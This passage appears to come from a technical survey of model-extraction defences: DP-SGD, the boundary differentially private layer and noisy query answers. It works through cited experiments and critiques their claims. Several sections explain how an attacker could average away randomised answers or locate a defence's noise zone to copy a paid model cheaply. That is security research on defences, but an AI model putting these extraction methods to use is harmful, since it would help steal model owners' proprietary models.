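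Suppose the payments firm trains a model with only two weights and sets C = 1. A fraud case that the model gets badly wrong has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary account has the gradient (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). With σ = 1, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 1, which is larger than either number in the sum. The sum grows with the batch but the noise does not, so a batch of several hundred examples still gives a usable direction.

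Without clipping, one unusual record could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would hide that change. Clipping limits the change to C, so the third step is the Gaussian mechanism with Δ₂ = C.

The accountant computes the guarantee for one step and composes it over all T steps. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* describes the usual analysis of a step as a game. The adversary knows q, σ and two datasets that differ in one person's record. It sees the noisy update and must guess which dataset produced it. The final ε therefore covers an attacker who watches the whole training run. A thief who only sends queries sees much less, but this does not lower the ε the owner can claim.

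The amount of noise required depends heavily on the method of composition. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 1,000 steps with C = 1 and a total budget of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001. A modern composition method requires noise with a standard deviation of 155. Adding up the budgets of the individual steps would require about 6,100, according to the formula for the Gaussian mechanism.

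Sampling reduces the privacy loss much more, because a record outside the batch cannot affect the step. In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) trained on 3,601 records in batches of 50, so each record took part in about 1.4% of the roughly 1,800 steps. A σ of about 1 was enough for a single-digit ε. However, they set δ to 1/N, which is too large for a sound guarantee.

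### What the settings do to ε and accuracy

| Setting | Effect on ε of raising it | Effect on accuracy of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | ε falls | Usually falls |
| Clipping bound C | None, because the noise grows with C | Rises while C is so small that it distorts the gradients, then falls as the noise grows |
| Sampling rate q | ε rises | Usually rises, because more examples share the same noise |
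| Number of steps T | ε rises | Rises until further training no longer helps |

*Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how differentially private training affects the accuracy of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Trained normally, the network was right on 60.7% of new images. Clipping at C = 10 without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, lowered its accuracy to 52.0%. With noise, accuracy fell to 48.5% at σ = 0.2, where ε was above 1,000. At σ = 0.5 it was 43.8%, about 17 points below normal training, and ε was still above 100, too high for a meaningful guarantee. At σ = 1, ε reached 8 and accuracy was 33.2%.

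Clipping makes a model learn less from the hardest examples, because they tend to have the longest gradients. Clipping also cannot replace the noise. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested the two separately by planting text in the training data and checking whether the model reproduced it. In one model, clipping alone cut the share of planted texts reproduced from 88.1% to 40.8% when each text appeared ten times. In Gemma 3 1B, when each text appeared 50 times, clipping alone raised the share from 61.7% to 83.3%. With full DP-SGD, no model reproduced any planted text.

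Noise harms large networks more than small ones. Training adds separate noise to the gradient for each weight, so for d weights the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of σC√d/B, while the averaged gradient is at most C long. With 60,000 weights, σ = 1 and batches of 50, the noise is about five times as long as the longest possible gradient. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at each step and largely cancels out. Trieu and colleagues trained three networks to detect faults from engine recordings and raised σ from 0.1 to 0.7. Accuracy dropped by 35% for AlexNet, the largest, and by 13% to 18% for the two smaller networks.

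Owners who start from a pre-trained model can avoid much of this loss, because they only have to train a small number of weights on the private data. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) adapted a three-billion-parameter language model to classify sentences as positive or negative. It scored 95.8% without DP. DP-SGD lowered the score by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and at most 7.6 points at ε = 1, even though they had deliberately corrupted up to 5% of the training records.

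### The ML-Doctor benchmark

Liu, Wen and colleagues built ML-Doctor to run several attacks, including model extraction, against the same models. They used four image collections: STL10 (animals and vehicles), UTKFace (faces labelled by race), FMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (faces in eight classes, based on whether the person wears make-up, is smiling and has an open mouth). They split each collection into four equal parts and trained the target model on one. The attacker sent the images from another part, the shadow dataset, to the target and used the probabilities it returned to train a surrogate with the same architecture. The researchers measured fidelity, which they call agreement, on unseen test images.

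The test of DP-SGD used a small four-layer network as the target. Two private versions were trained on each dataset, with different values of C and σ, keeping ε below 10 at δ = 0.00001.

| Dataset | Training images | ε | Target accuracy without DP | Target accuracy with DP | Agreement without DP | Agreement with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 3,250 | 8.8 / 9.6 | 51.6% | 34.7% / 31.3% | 66.3% | 50.1% / 48.3% |
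| UTKFace | 5,503 | 9.6 / 7.8 | 81.8% | 69.8% / 68.0% | 90.7% | 84.5% / 79.5% |
| FMNIST | 17,500 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 90.3% | 83.0% / 83.6% | 93.2% | 92.8% / 92.5% |
| CelebA | about 50,650 | 5.1 / 6.6 | 70.6% | 65.4% / 67.5% | 80.3% | 90.3% / 89.6% |

The accuracies come from the paper's table. The text mistakenly reports the UTKFace figures as STL10 results, which makes the private STL10 models look twice as accurate as they were.

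The strongest evidence for DP as a defence comes from STL10, where agreement fell by 16 to 18 points. But the target's accuracy also fell by 17 to 20 points. The resulting model recognises about one picture in three, so few people would want to buy or steal it. On FMNIST, the target lost about 7 points of accuracy, while agreement fell by less than one point. On CelebA, DP made the model slightly worse and much easier to copy.

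On three of the four datasets, the copy agreed more often with the private model that had the smaller ε, and therefore the stronger guarantee, though only by a point or two. The results were far more consistent for membership inference, the attack that DP is designed to limit. The accuracy of the strongest such attack on CelebA fell from 72.1% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

Agreement fell on the two small datasets and held steady or rose on the two large ones. A small dataset hurts the target model because DP-SGD needs more noise to reach the same ε. It also left the attacker with few queries, because the shadow dataset was as small as the target's training set. An attacker with more images might have done better on STL10, so the drop in agreement there may not be due to DP alone.

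### Why DP can make copying easier

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. Every ordinary target in ML-Doctor was right on 100% of its training images, yet the small network was right on only 52% of new STL10 images. Liu, Wen and colleagues found that heavily overfitted models were easier to attack with membership inference and harder to copy. Across their targets, the success of the two attacks correlated at −0.82. They reason that an overfitted model is harder to copy because its answers depend on the particular images it memorised, which the attacker doesn't have.

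Part of that correlation reflects the datasets, since STL10 is both the hardest to learn and the most overfitted. But on UTKFace and CelebA, membership inference also improved and extraction got worse as training increased from 10 to 100 epochs (passes through the data).

The noise in DP-SGD discourages memorisation, so it can remove the irregularities that make a model hard to copy. That would explain the rise in agreement on CelebA, and a further result supports this explanation. Liu, Wen and colleagues also tested an attacker who held 70% of the target's own training images. This attacker reached 75.4% agreement with the ordinary CelebA model, compared with 80.3% for the attacker with fresh images. They suggest that the target's predictions on memorised images were so confident that the probabilities contained little information. Both attackers reached 90.3% agreement with the first private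 model.

Another effect of DP-SGD could make the model harder to copy. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they were not designed for, cites evidence that DP-SGD leaves training records closer to the decision boundary. Near the boundary, a small error in the copy is enough to change the label, so fidelity should fall. This effect may have outweighed the loss of memorisation on STL10 but not on CelebA, though ML-Doctor did not measure the two separately.

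The survey listed the effect of DP on extraction as unexplored. Its account of overfitting also differs from ML-Doctor's. The survey argues that an overfitted target gives poor labels, so a copy trained on them has low accuracy. This argument applies only to the copy's accuracy, not to its fidelity.

Waheed and colleagues also studied extraction on CelebA and reached a fidelity of about 94%, while the best result in ML-Doctor's main tests was about 81%. They attribute the difference to their target models being less overfitted. But their task had two classes instead of eight, and even two unrelated models with their accuracy of 91% would agree on at least 82% of inputs.

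Waheed and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training are more informative. This defence trains a model on inputs altered to fool it and, like DP, often lowers accuracy. On LFW, a collection of face photographs, fidelity rose from 88% to nearly 100% as the target became less accurate. On CIFAR-10, with the strongest version of the defence, the target was about 62% accurate and the copy matched it on about 87% of images, some 8 points more than with a weaker version. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the defence makes decision boundaries more predictable. They did not test extraction against DP-SGD, so these results are only indirect evidence that DP-SGD can lower accuracy while raising fidelity.

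### An experiment that measured the accuracy gap

Trieu and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD hinders copying. They imagine a factory in which an attacker has taken over a sensor device and uses it to query a model on a nearby server. The model, a small network called LeNet, detects engine faults from recordings in FordA, a public dataset with 3,601 training and 1,320 test examples.

Trieu and colleagues trained targets with eleven values of σ, from 0.1 to 2.0. The attacker held either 15% or 30% of the test recordings and made an equal number of synthetic ones by adding a little noise to the real ones. This gave about 400 or 800 queries, and the target returned only a label for each. The surrogate was a LeNet trained on these labels without DP. They then subtracted the surrogate's accuracy from the target's, both measured on the remaining recordings, and repeated everything with five random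 seeds. They interpret a larger gap to mean that extraction is harder.

| σ | Accuracy gap, attacker with 15% of the recordings | Accuracy gap, attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 15 points | 9.7 points |
| 0.5 | about 10 points | 5.2 points |
| 2.0 | about 5 points | 2.4 points |

By Trieu and colleagues' own measure, noise made extraction easier. They recommend medium noise because it leaves a "larger and more desirable" gap of about 10 points for the weaker attacker. That gap is larger than at σ = 2.0 but smaller than at σ = 0.1. For the stronger attacker, the gap widened slightly, from 5.2 points at σ = 0.5 to 6.2 points at σ = 0.7, but stayed well below its starting value.

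But the gap shrank mostly because the target became less accurate, so the smaller gap does not prove that copying became easier. For the weaker attacker, the target's accuracy fell from about 72% to 60% as σ rose from 0.1 to 2.0, while the surrogate's fell only from about 57% to 55%. The surrogate was never much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

An accuracy gap is also a poor measure of fidelity. In a two-class task, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, their agreement, or fidelity, can lie anywhere between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. At σ = 0.1, accuracies of 72% and 57% allow any fidelity from 29% to 85%, and at σ = 2.0, accuracies of 60% and 55% allow any from 15% to 95%. The published figures therefore don't show whether fidelity rose or fell between the two settings.

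The gap between the target's accuracy and the copy's can be negative. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained copies on the probabilities from their ordinary photograph classifier, the copies scored 63.4% to 63.9% and the target scored 60.7%. A copy that scores three points higher than its target must classify at least 3% of the images differently, so it is not a perfect copy, although a negative gap would suggest a more successful theft than a gap of zero.

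The FordA experiment also lacks an undefended target for comparison. An ordinary LeNet scored 80.4% on the same data, about 8 points more than the model with σ = 0.1, but Trieu and colleagues did not try to copy it. Without that test, we can't tell whether DP-SGD changed the attacker's success.

### Agreement on housing data

Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, included an undefended target and directly measured agreement between the copy and the target. Their service returned each prediction with a counterfactual explanation, which is a similar input that would receive a different answer. A bank might use one to tell a customer that it would have approved a smaller loan. An attacker can use it as an extra point to help locate the decision boundary.

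One target model predicted whether house prices in an area were above or below the median. The attacker sent it between 50 and 1,000 random inputs and trained a much smaller network on the responses. When the target was trained without differential privacy, the copy's agreement with it rose from 70% with 50 queries to 80% with 1,000. Agreement peaked at 76% when the target was trained with a noise level of 0.1, and at 75% with a noise level of 0.5.

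The reduction is real, but the privacy guarantee is very unlikely to have caused it. The paper reports no values of ε, but in the FordA experiment σ = 0.1 corresponded to an ε of at least 10,000, which is too large to protect anyone. ε falls steeply as σ grows, yet most of the drop in agreement had already happened at σ = 0.1, and five times as much noise lowered agreement by only one more point. Clipping, or some other difference between ordinary and private training, is a more likely explanation.

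Noise in the explanations had a larger effect. When Ezzeddine and colleagues left the target model unchanged and trained the generator of counterfactuals with a noise level of 0.9, agreement after 1,000 queries was 72%. But the noise also made the explanations almost useless. Following one raised the model's confidence in the desired answer by an average of only 0.06, compared with 0.49 without the noise.

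### Language models trained with DP and then distilled

Distilling a privately trained language model resembles model extraction, except that the owner cooperates. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) used distillation to train a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They trained two three-billion-parameter teachers with DP-SGD. One wrote synthetic summaries and the other scored them for each of 50 codes. A one-billion-parameter student then learned from the synthetic summaries and the scores, without seeing any real patient records. The teachers split the privacy budget, so for a student with ε = 2, the teacher that scored the summaries was trained at ε = 1.

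The table gives the micro-F1 score on real summaries. This score combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. A perfect model would score 1, and an ordinary model with one billion parameters scored 0.521.

| Total ε | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.289 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.330 |

The noise made the teachers perform much worse, but much smaller students still matched them. An attacker who only wanted a model that performed as well as the teacher would have succeeded at every privacy budget. These scores do not establish fidelity, meaning how often student and teacher agree, which Dufour and Duncan did not report.

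A real attacker would also have less to work with than the students, which received the teacher's raw scores for every code and synthetic summaries from a generator trained on real ones. The scores seem to have mattered more. Students that learned from synthetic summaries without a teacher's scores stayed at about 0.22 at every privacy budget, even though the whole budget went to the generator.

*DP-OPD* (2026) instead starts with a teacher trained without DP and adds noise only to the student's updates, which avoids having to train a large model with DP. If the payments firm did this, it could offer the student to customers, but it would have to keep the teacher off the public service, because a copy of the teacher would have no privacy guarantee.

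## Adding noise to answers near the decision boundary

The boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) adds noise to a trained model's answers, whereas DP-SGD adds noise during training. For some queries, BDPL replaces the model's label with a wrong one before the customer sees it. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) proposed the layer in *BDPL* for models with two labels. They adapted it to more labels and tested it on image networks in an extended version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (2020).

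The layer targets the queries that are most useful to a thief. Suppose the payments firm's model labels one account as fraud and a very different account as legitimate. The decision boundary could cross the line between them anywhere. A thief can query the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries shrink the segment that contains the crossing point by a factor of about 1,000. Zheng and colleagues observed that many extraction attacks use this technique, called line search, or something similar. They assumed that most customers ask about clearer cases, so noise near the boundary should hurt thieves more than customers.

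### Finding the sensitive queries

The owner chooses a width Δ, and the boundary-sensitive zone is the set of inputs closer than Δ to the decision boundary. In most of the experiments, Δ was 1/8, with every feature scaled to between −1 and 1.

A neural network's boundary has no simple formula, so the layer cannot calculate the distance directly. Instead, it raises and lowers each feature of the query by Δ, one feature at a time, and runs the model on each altered input, called a corner point. If the label changes at any corner point, the query counts as sensitive. A query with d features has 2d corner points, though the layer can stop as soon as one label changes.

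Suppose a model with two features answers "fraud" when the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 is positive. An account at (0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.2. Changing x₁ by 1/8 moves the score to 0.325 or 0.075, so the label stays the same. Raising x₂ by 1/8 moves the score to −0.05, which changes the label, so the query is sensitive.

If a label changes, the boundary is within Δ. If no label changes, the boundary is guaranteed to be further away only when the owner measures distance by adding up the changes in all features (the Manhattan distance). With ordinary Euclidean distance, the test can miss sensitive queries. For example, an account at (0.5, 0.37) has a score of 0.26, and every corner point has the same label as the account, although the boundary is only 0.116 away. Both papers describe the test as free of false negatives, but their theorem shows that it is free of false positives.

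The test misses more queries near the boundary as the number of features grows. If a linear model gives d features equal weight, the test detects only queries within a Euclidean distance of Δ/√d from the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so for such a model the zone would extend only about Δ/55 from the boundary. Intuitively, changing one colour value of one pixel rarely changes a network's classification of an image. The full test would also take 6,144 extra runs of the model for each image outside the zone. Zheng and colleagues propose testing only a sample of the corner points to save time.

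### The guarantee and the amount of noise

Let y₁ and y₂ be the model's true labels for two queries in the zone, and let A(y₁) and A(y₂) be the labels that the service returns. The layer satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy (BDP) if, for every such pair,

e^−ε ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε.

When ε is small, an attacker who sees the noisy answers to two queries near the decision boundary can hardly tell whether their true labels are the same, and so whether the boundary runs between them. The definition has the form of a DP guarantee but does not protect training records. Outside the zone around the boundary, the service returns exact answers, which can reveal as much about a training record as they would without the defence.

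To satisfy the definition, the layer uses boundary randomised response. It keeps the true label of a sensitive query with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and otherwise returns the opposite label. The formula comes from considering two answers that are both "fraud". The true labels are the same if the layer kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ if it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of these two probabilities to e^ε and solving for p gives the formula. If the two answers differ, the ratio is inverted, and the lower limit in the definition holds.

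For ε = 0.01, the value used in most of the experiments, the square root is 0.142 and the denominator is 4.020. The layer therefore keeps the true label with probability 0.535 and flips it otherwise, which is close to tossing a coin. For ε = 1, it keeps the label with probability 0.840.

These budgets are on a different scale from those of ordinary differential privacy. Ordinary randomised response with a budget of ε₀ keeps the true answer with probability e^ε₀ / (1 + e^ε₀). A probability of 0.535 corresponds to ε₀ = ln(0.535/0.465), or about 0.14, which is 14 times the BDP budget for the same noise. For small budgets, ε₀ is roughly √(2ε), where ε is the BDP budget. The budgets differ because BDP limits what two noisy answers reveal about whether two labels match, while ordinary DP limits what one noisy answer reveals about one label.

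| BDP budget ε | True label kept | Label flipped | Ordinary DP budget for the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.41 |
| 0.16 | 64.1% | 35.9% | 0.58 |
| 0.64 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 1.26 |
| 1 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 1.66 |

The proof also implicitly assumes that the attacker starts with no idea what the labels are. An attacker who already knows one of the two labels learns more from the other answer. At ε = 0.01, that answer changes the odds that the labels match by a factor of 1.15, whereas the guarantee suggests a factor of at most 1.01. If two queries are almost identical, any attacker would expect their labels to match before seeing an answer. The ratio in the definition is then far above e^ε, whatever the layer does. Ordinary DP avoids this problem because it limits how far an output can shift the attacker's odds, not the odds themselves.

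Finally, the layer stores its answer to each sensitive query and returns the same answer if the query is repeated. Without this cache, an attacker could repeat a query and take the majority answer. Oliynyk and colleagues report that an attack based on repeated queries nevertheless broke BDPL.

### More than two labels, and noise without a fixed zone

With more than two labels, the layer also needs a rule for choosing which wrong label to return. It uses the most common new label among the corner points where the label changed, called the counter class. Suppose a model sorts accounts into "legitimate", "suspicious" and "fraud". If an account labelled "suspicious" has seven corner points labelled "fraud" and two labelled "legitimate", the counter class is "fraud". The layer then returns either "suspicious" or "fraud", with the same probabilities as before. The BDP guarantee applies separately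 to the boundary between each pair of classes.

A fixed zone forces the owner to make an awkward choice. If Δ is too small, part of the boundary region stays exposed, and if it is too large, customers get noise they did not need. The 2020 version therefore offers an alternative in which the noise fades gradually with distance. It estimates the distance to the boundary by repeating the corner test with larger or smaller steps, then replaces ε in the formula with

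c = ε · distance / Δ.

The noise at distance Δ from the boundary is the same as in the original layer, and it is stronger closer to the boundary. But the new layer also adds some noise to answers far from the boundary. With ε = 0.16 and Δ = 1/8, it flips 40% of labels at a distance of 1/16, 36% at 1/8, 22% at 1/2 and 12% at 1. A bank that asks about an obviously legitimate account would sometimes get the answer that it is fraudulent.

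### What the experiments found

Zheng and colleagues first tested the layer on small models trained on tabular data. The tasks were to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and to predict income and race from census records and happiness from a social survey. For each task they trained a logistic regression and a network with 20 hidden neurons. The attacker used line search, sent up to 20,000 queries and trained a copy with the same architecture as the target.

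The next experiments used larger convolutional networks trained on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The attack was ActiveThief, which draws its queries from a pool of unrelated photographs. One version of the attack picks photographs at random, while a stronger version picks a varied set close to the current copy's decision boundary.

| Target | Attacker's queries | Fall in fidelity | Customers who got the model's own label |
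|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on tabular data | Line search | Up to 12 points | Over 80%, with one exception |
| MNIST network | Random photographs | 1.5 points | Over 90% |
| MNIST network | Photographs near the boundary | 4 points | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Random photographs | 1.5 points | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 network | Photographs near the boundary | 2.7 points | Over 90% |

The 12-point fall in fidelity is less impressive than it looks. For the small models, this part of the study measured fidelity only on queries inside the zone, where the defence adds noise. The fall over all inputs was probably smaller, because the attacker receives exact answers outside it. The fall was also only 5 to 6 points for the two small networks with more than two labels.

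The layer did better than noise spread evenly over all queries. On the mushroom data, Zheng and colleagues adjusted the even noise until the copy's overall fidelity was about the same under both defences. Inside the zone, fidelity was 5 to 7 points lower with the layer than with the even noise. That supports concentrating noise near the boundary, at least against an attacker who searches there.

The width of the zone affected fidelity more than the privacy budget did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered fidelity by up to 12 points. Reducing the budget, ε, from 0.64 to 0.01 more than doubled the share of flipped labels in the zone, but lowered fidelity by at most 4 points. The budget had a stronger effect in the version without a fixed zone, where the same reduction lowered fidelity by up to 25 points for the logistic regression trained on the social survey and 15 points for the network.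 However, the share of correct labels that customers received also changed by about 35 points.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption that ordinary queries lie far from the boundary. At ε = 0.01 the layer flips 46.5% of the labels in the zone and none outside it. For customers to get the wrong label for 10% of their queries, about 22% of their queries must therefore be in the zone, and for 20%, about 43% must be. These rates of wrong labels are typical of the small models, and the queries came from ordinary test data. *CITED* still relied on the same assumption in 2026, though it uses boundary queries to mark ownership of a GNN and does not add noise to answers.

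In one example from the paper, an attacker facing no defence used 15,000 queries to raise fidelity from 90% to 97%. The defence layer cancelled that 7-point gain but reduced accuracy for customers by 11 points. Zheng and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because the last few points of fidelity take an attacker so many queries to gain, though a customer using the model to screen for fraud might disagree.

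### Does the protection hold for any number of queries?

Zheng and colleagues state that the attacker cannot learn the boundary to better than a set precision, "no matter how many queries are issued". They cite their plots, in which fidelity levels off after 5,000 to 20,000 queries, and call this level a theoretical upper bound. But a plateau observed with particular attacks does not establish a theoretical bound. The BDP definition does not imply a limit on fidelity either, because it covers only two answers at a time.

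The layer draws its noise independently for each new query, so an attacker can average it away by sending many slightly different queries. Suppose the model labels every account in one small patch of the zone as fraud, and the attacker sends 800 distinct queries from that patch. At ε = 0.01, about 428 answers will be "fraud", compared with about 372 if the model's label were "legitimate". The count has a standard deviation of about 14, so 428 is two standard deviations above an even split, and the majority answer matches the model's label about 98% of the time. The cache does not prevent this, because changing a feature in the sixth decimal place makes a new query.

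The number of queries needed for this confidence is about 8/ε. Repeated queries also weaken the privacy guarantee under ordinary composition. Each answer has an ordinary DP budget of 0.14, so 800 answers about the same label have a total budget of about 113.

An attacker who has to average out the noise pays more but can still extract the model. The attacker could find where one line through the zone crosses the boundary, to within a thousandth, by halving the interval eight times with 800 queries per step, or 6,400 in total. At the price Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon in 2016, that would cost about 70 cents. A linear model with 113 features, like the one for mushrooms, has a boundary fixed by 113 such points, which would cost roughly $80. An owner could make this harder by limiting queries or rounding the inputs so that near-copies become identical. A transductive GNN service that accepts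 only account numbers would also leave the attacker fewer near-copies to send.

The noise can even help the attacker by revealing where the zone is. Ten neighbouring queries on the same side of the boundary always get the same label outside the zone, but inside it, at ε = 0.01, all ten agree only about once in 400 times. Ten queries are therefore enough to tell whether a patch lies in the zone. For a linear model, the zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, so the boundary lies halfway between the zone's edges. On a given line, an attacker could find both edges to within a thousandth with a few hundred queries. Stronger noise would not prevent this, since the method works just as well when the layer chooses between the two labels with equal probability. The version without a fixed zone should resist the method better because it has no sharp edges.

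Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence's settings, so their threat model includes both strategies, but they tested neither. The copies in their experiments learned from the noisy labels as if they were correct, which may be why fidelity levelled off.

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) criticises BDPL because Zheng and colleagues do not discuss how an owner should set the privacy budget, and because fidelity approaches 90% when the attacker sends many queries.

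### A theorem for fair coins

Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, try to explain the plateau mathematically. They consider a service that replaces every label in some region with a fair coin toss. They also assume that there is a second candidate model, which gives the same labels as the service's model outside the region and the opposite labels inside it. The coin tosses fit both models equally well, so an attacker looking for the model that best fits the answers has to guess between them.

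If the region contains 20% of the queries, customers get a wrong label 10% of the time. The attacker ends up with either a perfect copy or one that is wrong on 20% of inputs, so in this setting the defence gives customers and the attacker the same average error, 10%.

Xian and colleagues compared this prediction with the results for BDPL. As the number of queries grew to 20,000, both the share of correct answers to customers and the fidelity of the copy moved towards 80%. They conclude that the theory fits well. But the match is partly a coincidence, because the customer figure covers all test queries, while the fidelity figure covers only queries in the zone.

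The theorem also doesn't apply to BDPL at any positive ε, because the layer's noise is not a fair coin. Xian and colleagues treat it as one and give its flip rate as 0.48, but the formula gives 0.465. At that rate, the true model disagrees with 46.5% of the answers in the zone and its rival with 53.5%, so an attacker with enough answers can tell which model fits better. For logistic regression, the theorem's assumption fails even with a fair coin, because the rival's label would have to change three times along a line through the zone and a linear model's label can change only once.

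In a separate test with a simple two-feature model, Xian and colleagues let an algorithm choose the attacker's 200 queries while the service distorted its answers with a sine wave. Queries that began in regions with flipped labels gradually moved to regions with correct ones. The defence was not BDPL, but the result shows how an attacker who accounts for a defence can avoid its noise.

### Stated limits and later defences

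Zheng and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. The layer changes only labels, so it doesn't protect a service that returns probabilities. Attackers who use natural data send fewer queries near the boundary, so the layer adds noise to fewer of the answers they receive. The corner test can behave unpredictably for inputs with thousands of features, and altered images may look so unlike real ones that the model's labels for them mean little. They suggest measuring distance inside the network, where there are fewer dimensions, or using gradients. They also note that a single counter class concentrates the errors on certain pairs of labels. Spreading the errors over all the labels would require a new proof.

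A later thesis from the university where BDPL originated, Xiao's *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods* (2025), rates BDPL as only a partial defence against each of ten extraction attacks. Xiao's own experiments did not include BDPL, but they show how much a result can depend on the attacker's skill. Against another defence that alters answers, one attack on a clothing-image classifier reached 51.5% fidelity. Fidelity rose to 88.6% when the attacker started the copy from better initial weights, made it wider and trained it for longer.

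*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that, apart from a small probability of failure, the label returned for a query is the same for every input within a certain distance of it. An observer who sees the label therefore cannot work out the exact input. The service adds noise to many copies of the query, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. At the strongest setting, an attack that reconstructs faces typical of the training data succeeded 4% of the time, down from 73%.

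The noise did not work well against extraction. When Jin and colleagues let an attacker train a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from its labels, the copy became less accurate as the noise grew, but so did the service. They conclude that hiding the fine detail around each query does not stop an attacker from learning the model's overall behaviour from many queries. They measured the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity, so the copy may have matched the less accurate service as closely as it would have matched the original without the noise.

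*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) presents the closest successor to BDPL, a defence for services that make a prediction but return only the best decision based on it. For example, a video platform might predict how likely a user is to click on each of five types of video and then decide which types to recommend. An attacker sees only the recommendations and tries to reconstruct the predictions.

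When a prediction is close to the point where the best decision would change, the service lists the best decision and its near rivals. It picks one at random and stores the choice for that list, whereas BDPL stores an answer for each exact query. Later queries with the same list get the same decision, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging over 800 near-copies. The owner sets an angle that determines how close a rival must be to be listed. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the average loss in decision quality is at most proportional to this angle. They do not claim a differential privacy guarantee.

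In tests on synthetic data, an attacker could copy the undefended service's prediction model almost completely within 3,000 queries. With the defence, the copy's error was still higher after 3,000 queries, though it was falling. The defence hindered an attack that concentrated on the boundary more than it hindered less targeted ones, and an even mix of boundary queries and uniformly spread ones did best or nearly best. The paper also proves a minimum error for the copy, but only for attackers who assume every answer is the best decision. It leaves attackers who model the defence to future work.

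Storing one answer for each set of candidates also has a drawback, which is clearest with two labels. Near the boundary the candidates are always "fraud" and "legitimate", so every query there gets whichever label the service drew first. This only moves the boundary that customers see slightly to one side. A thief who copies the shifted boundary gets some of the hidden model's labels wrong, but the copy can still match every answer the service sells.

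## Repeated queries, correlated noise and privacy budgets for answers

The averaging that weakens BDPL works against any service that adds fresh, independent noise to every answer. If an attacker repeats a query enough times, the average comes as close to the true answer as they like. Researchers have tried to fix this by reusing old answers, increasing the noise as queries accumulate and correlating the noise across queries.

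### How averaging removes noise

Suppose the payments firm offers a linear model that gives an account with features x₁ and x₂ the risk score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. The firm adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to each score. The noise has a standard deviation of √2, so a single answer is typically off by about 1.4. The attacker queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose true scores are 1, 4 and −1. The first score is the offset, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. As with logistic regression, n + 1 independent queries are enough for a model with n features.

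If the attacker sends each query r times and averages the answers, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √r. Each estimated weight is the difference between two averages, so its typical error is √2 times that of the offset.

| Answers per query (r) | Total queries | Typical error of the offset | Typical error of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

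Each answer uses more of the privacy budget. 300 answers use a total of ε = 300 if one training record can change a score by at most 1.

Random label flips have the same weakness. Xian and colleagues prove that an attacker with unlimited answers recovers the target exactly by choosing the model that disagrees with the fewest answers, if the flip probability is below one half for every query. If it is above one half for every query, the same method produces a copy that is wrong on every input, but an attacker who noticed this could reverse the labels.

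The proposition describes the limit of unlimited queries, and a flip rate close to one half can greatly increase the number of queries the attack needs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. On that view, noisy answers force the attacker to send more queries or accept a less accurate copy.

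### The query-flooding attack

The attack in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines averaging with equation solving. It doubles the number of repetitions until the 95% confidence interval for each true answer is narrow enough. It then solves for the coefficients of a linear model or, if the target is a neural network, trains a copy on the averaged answers.

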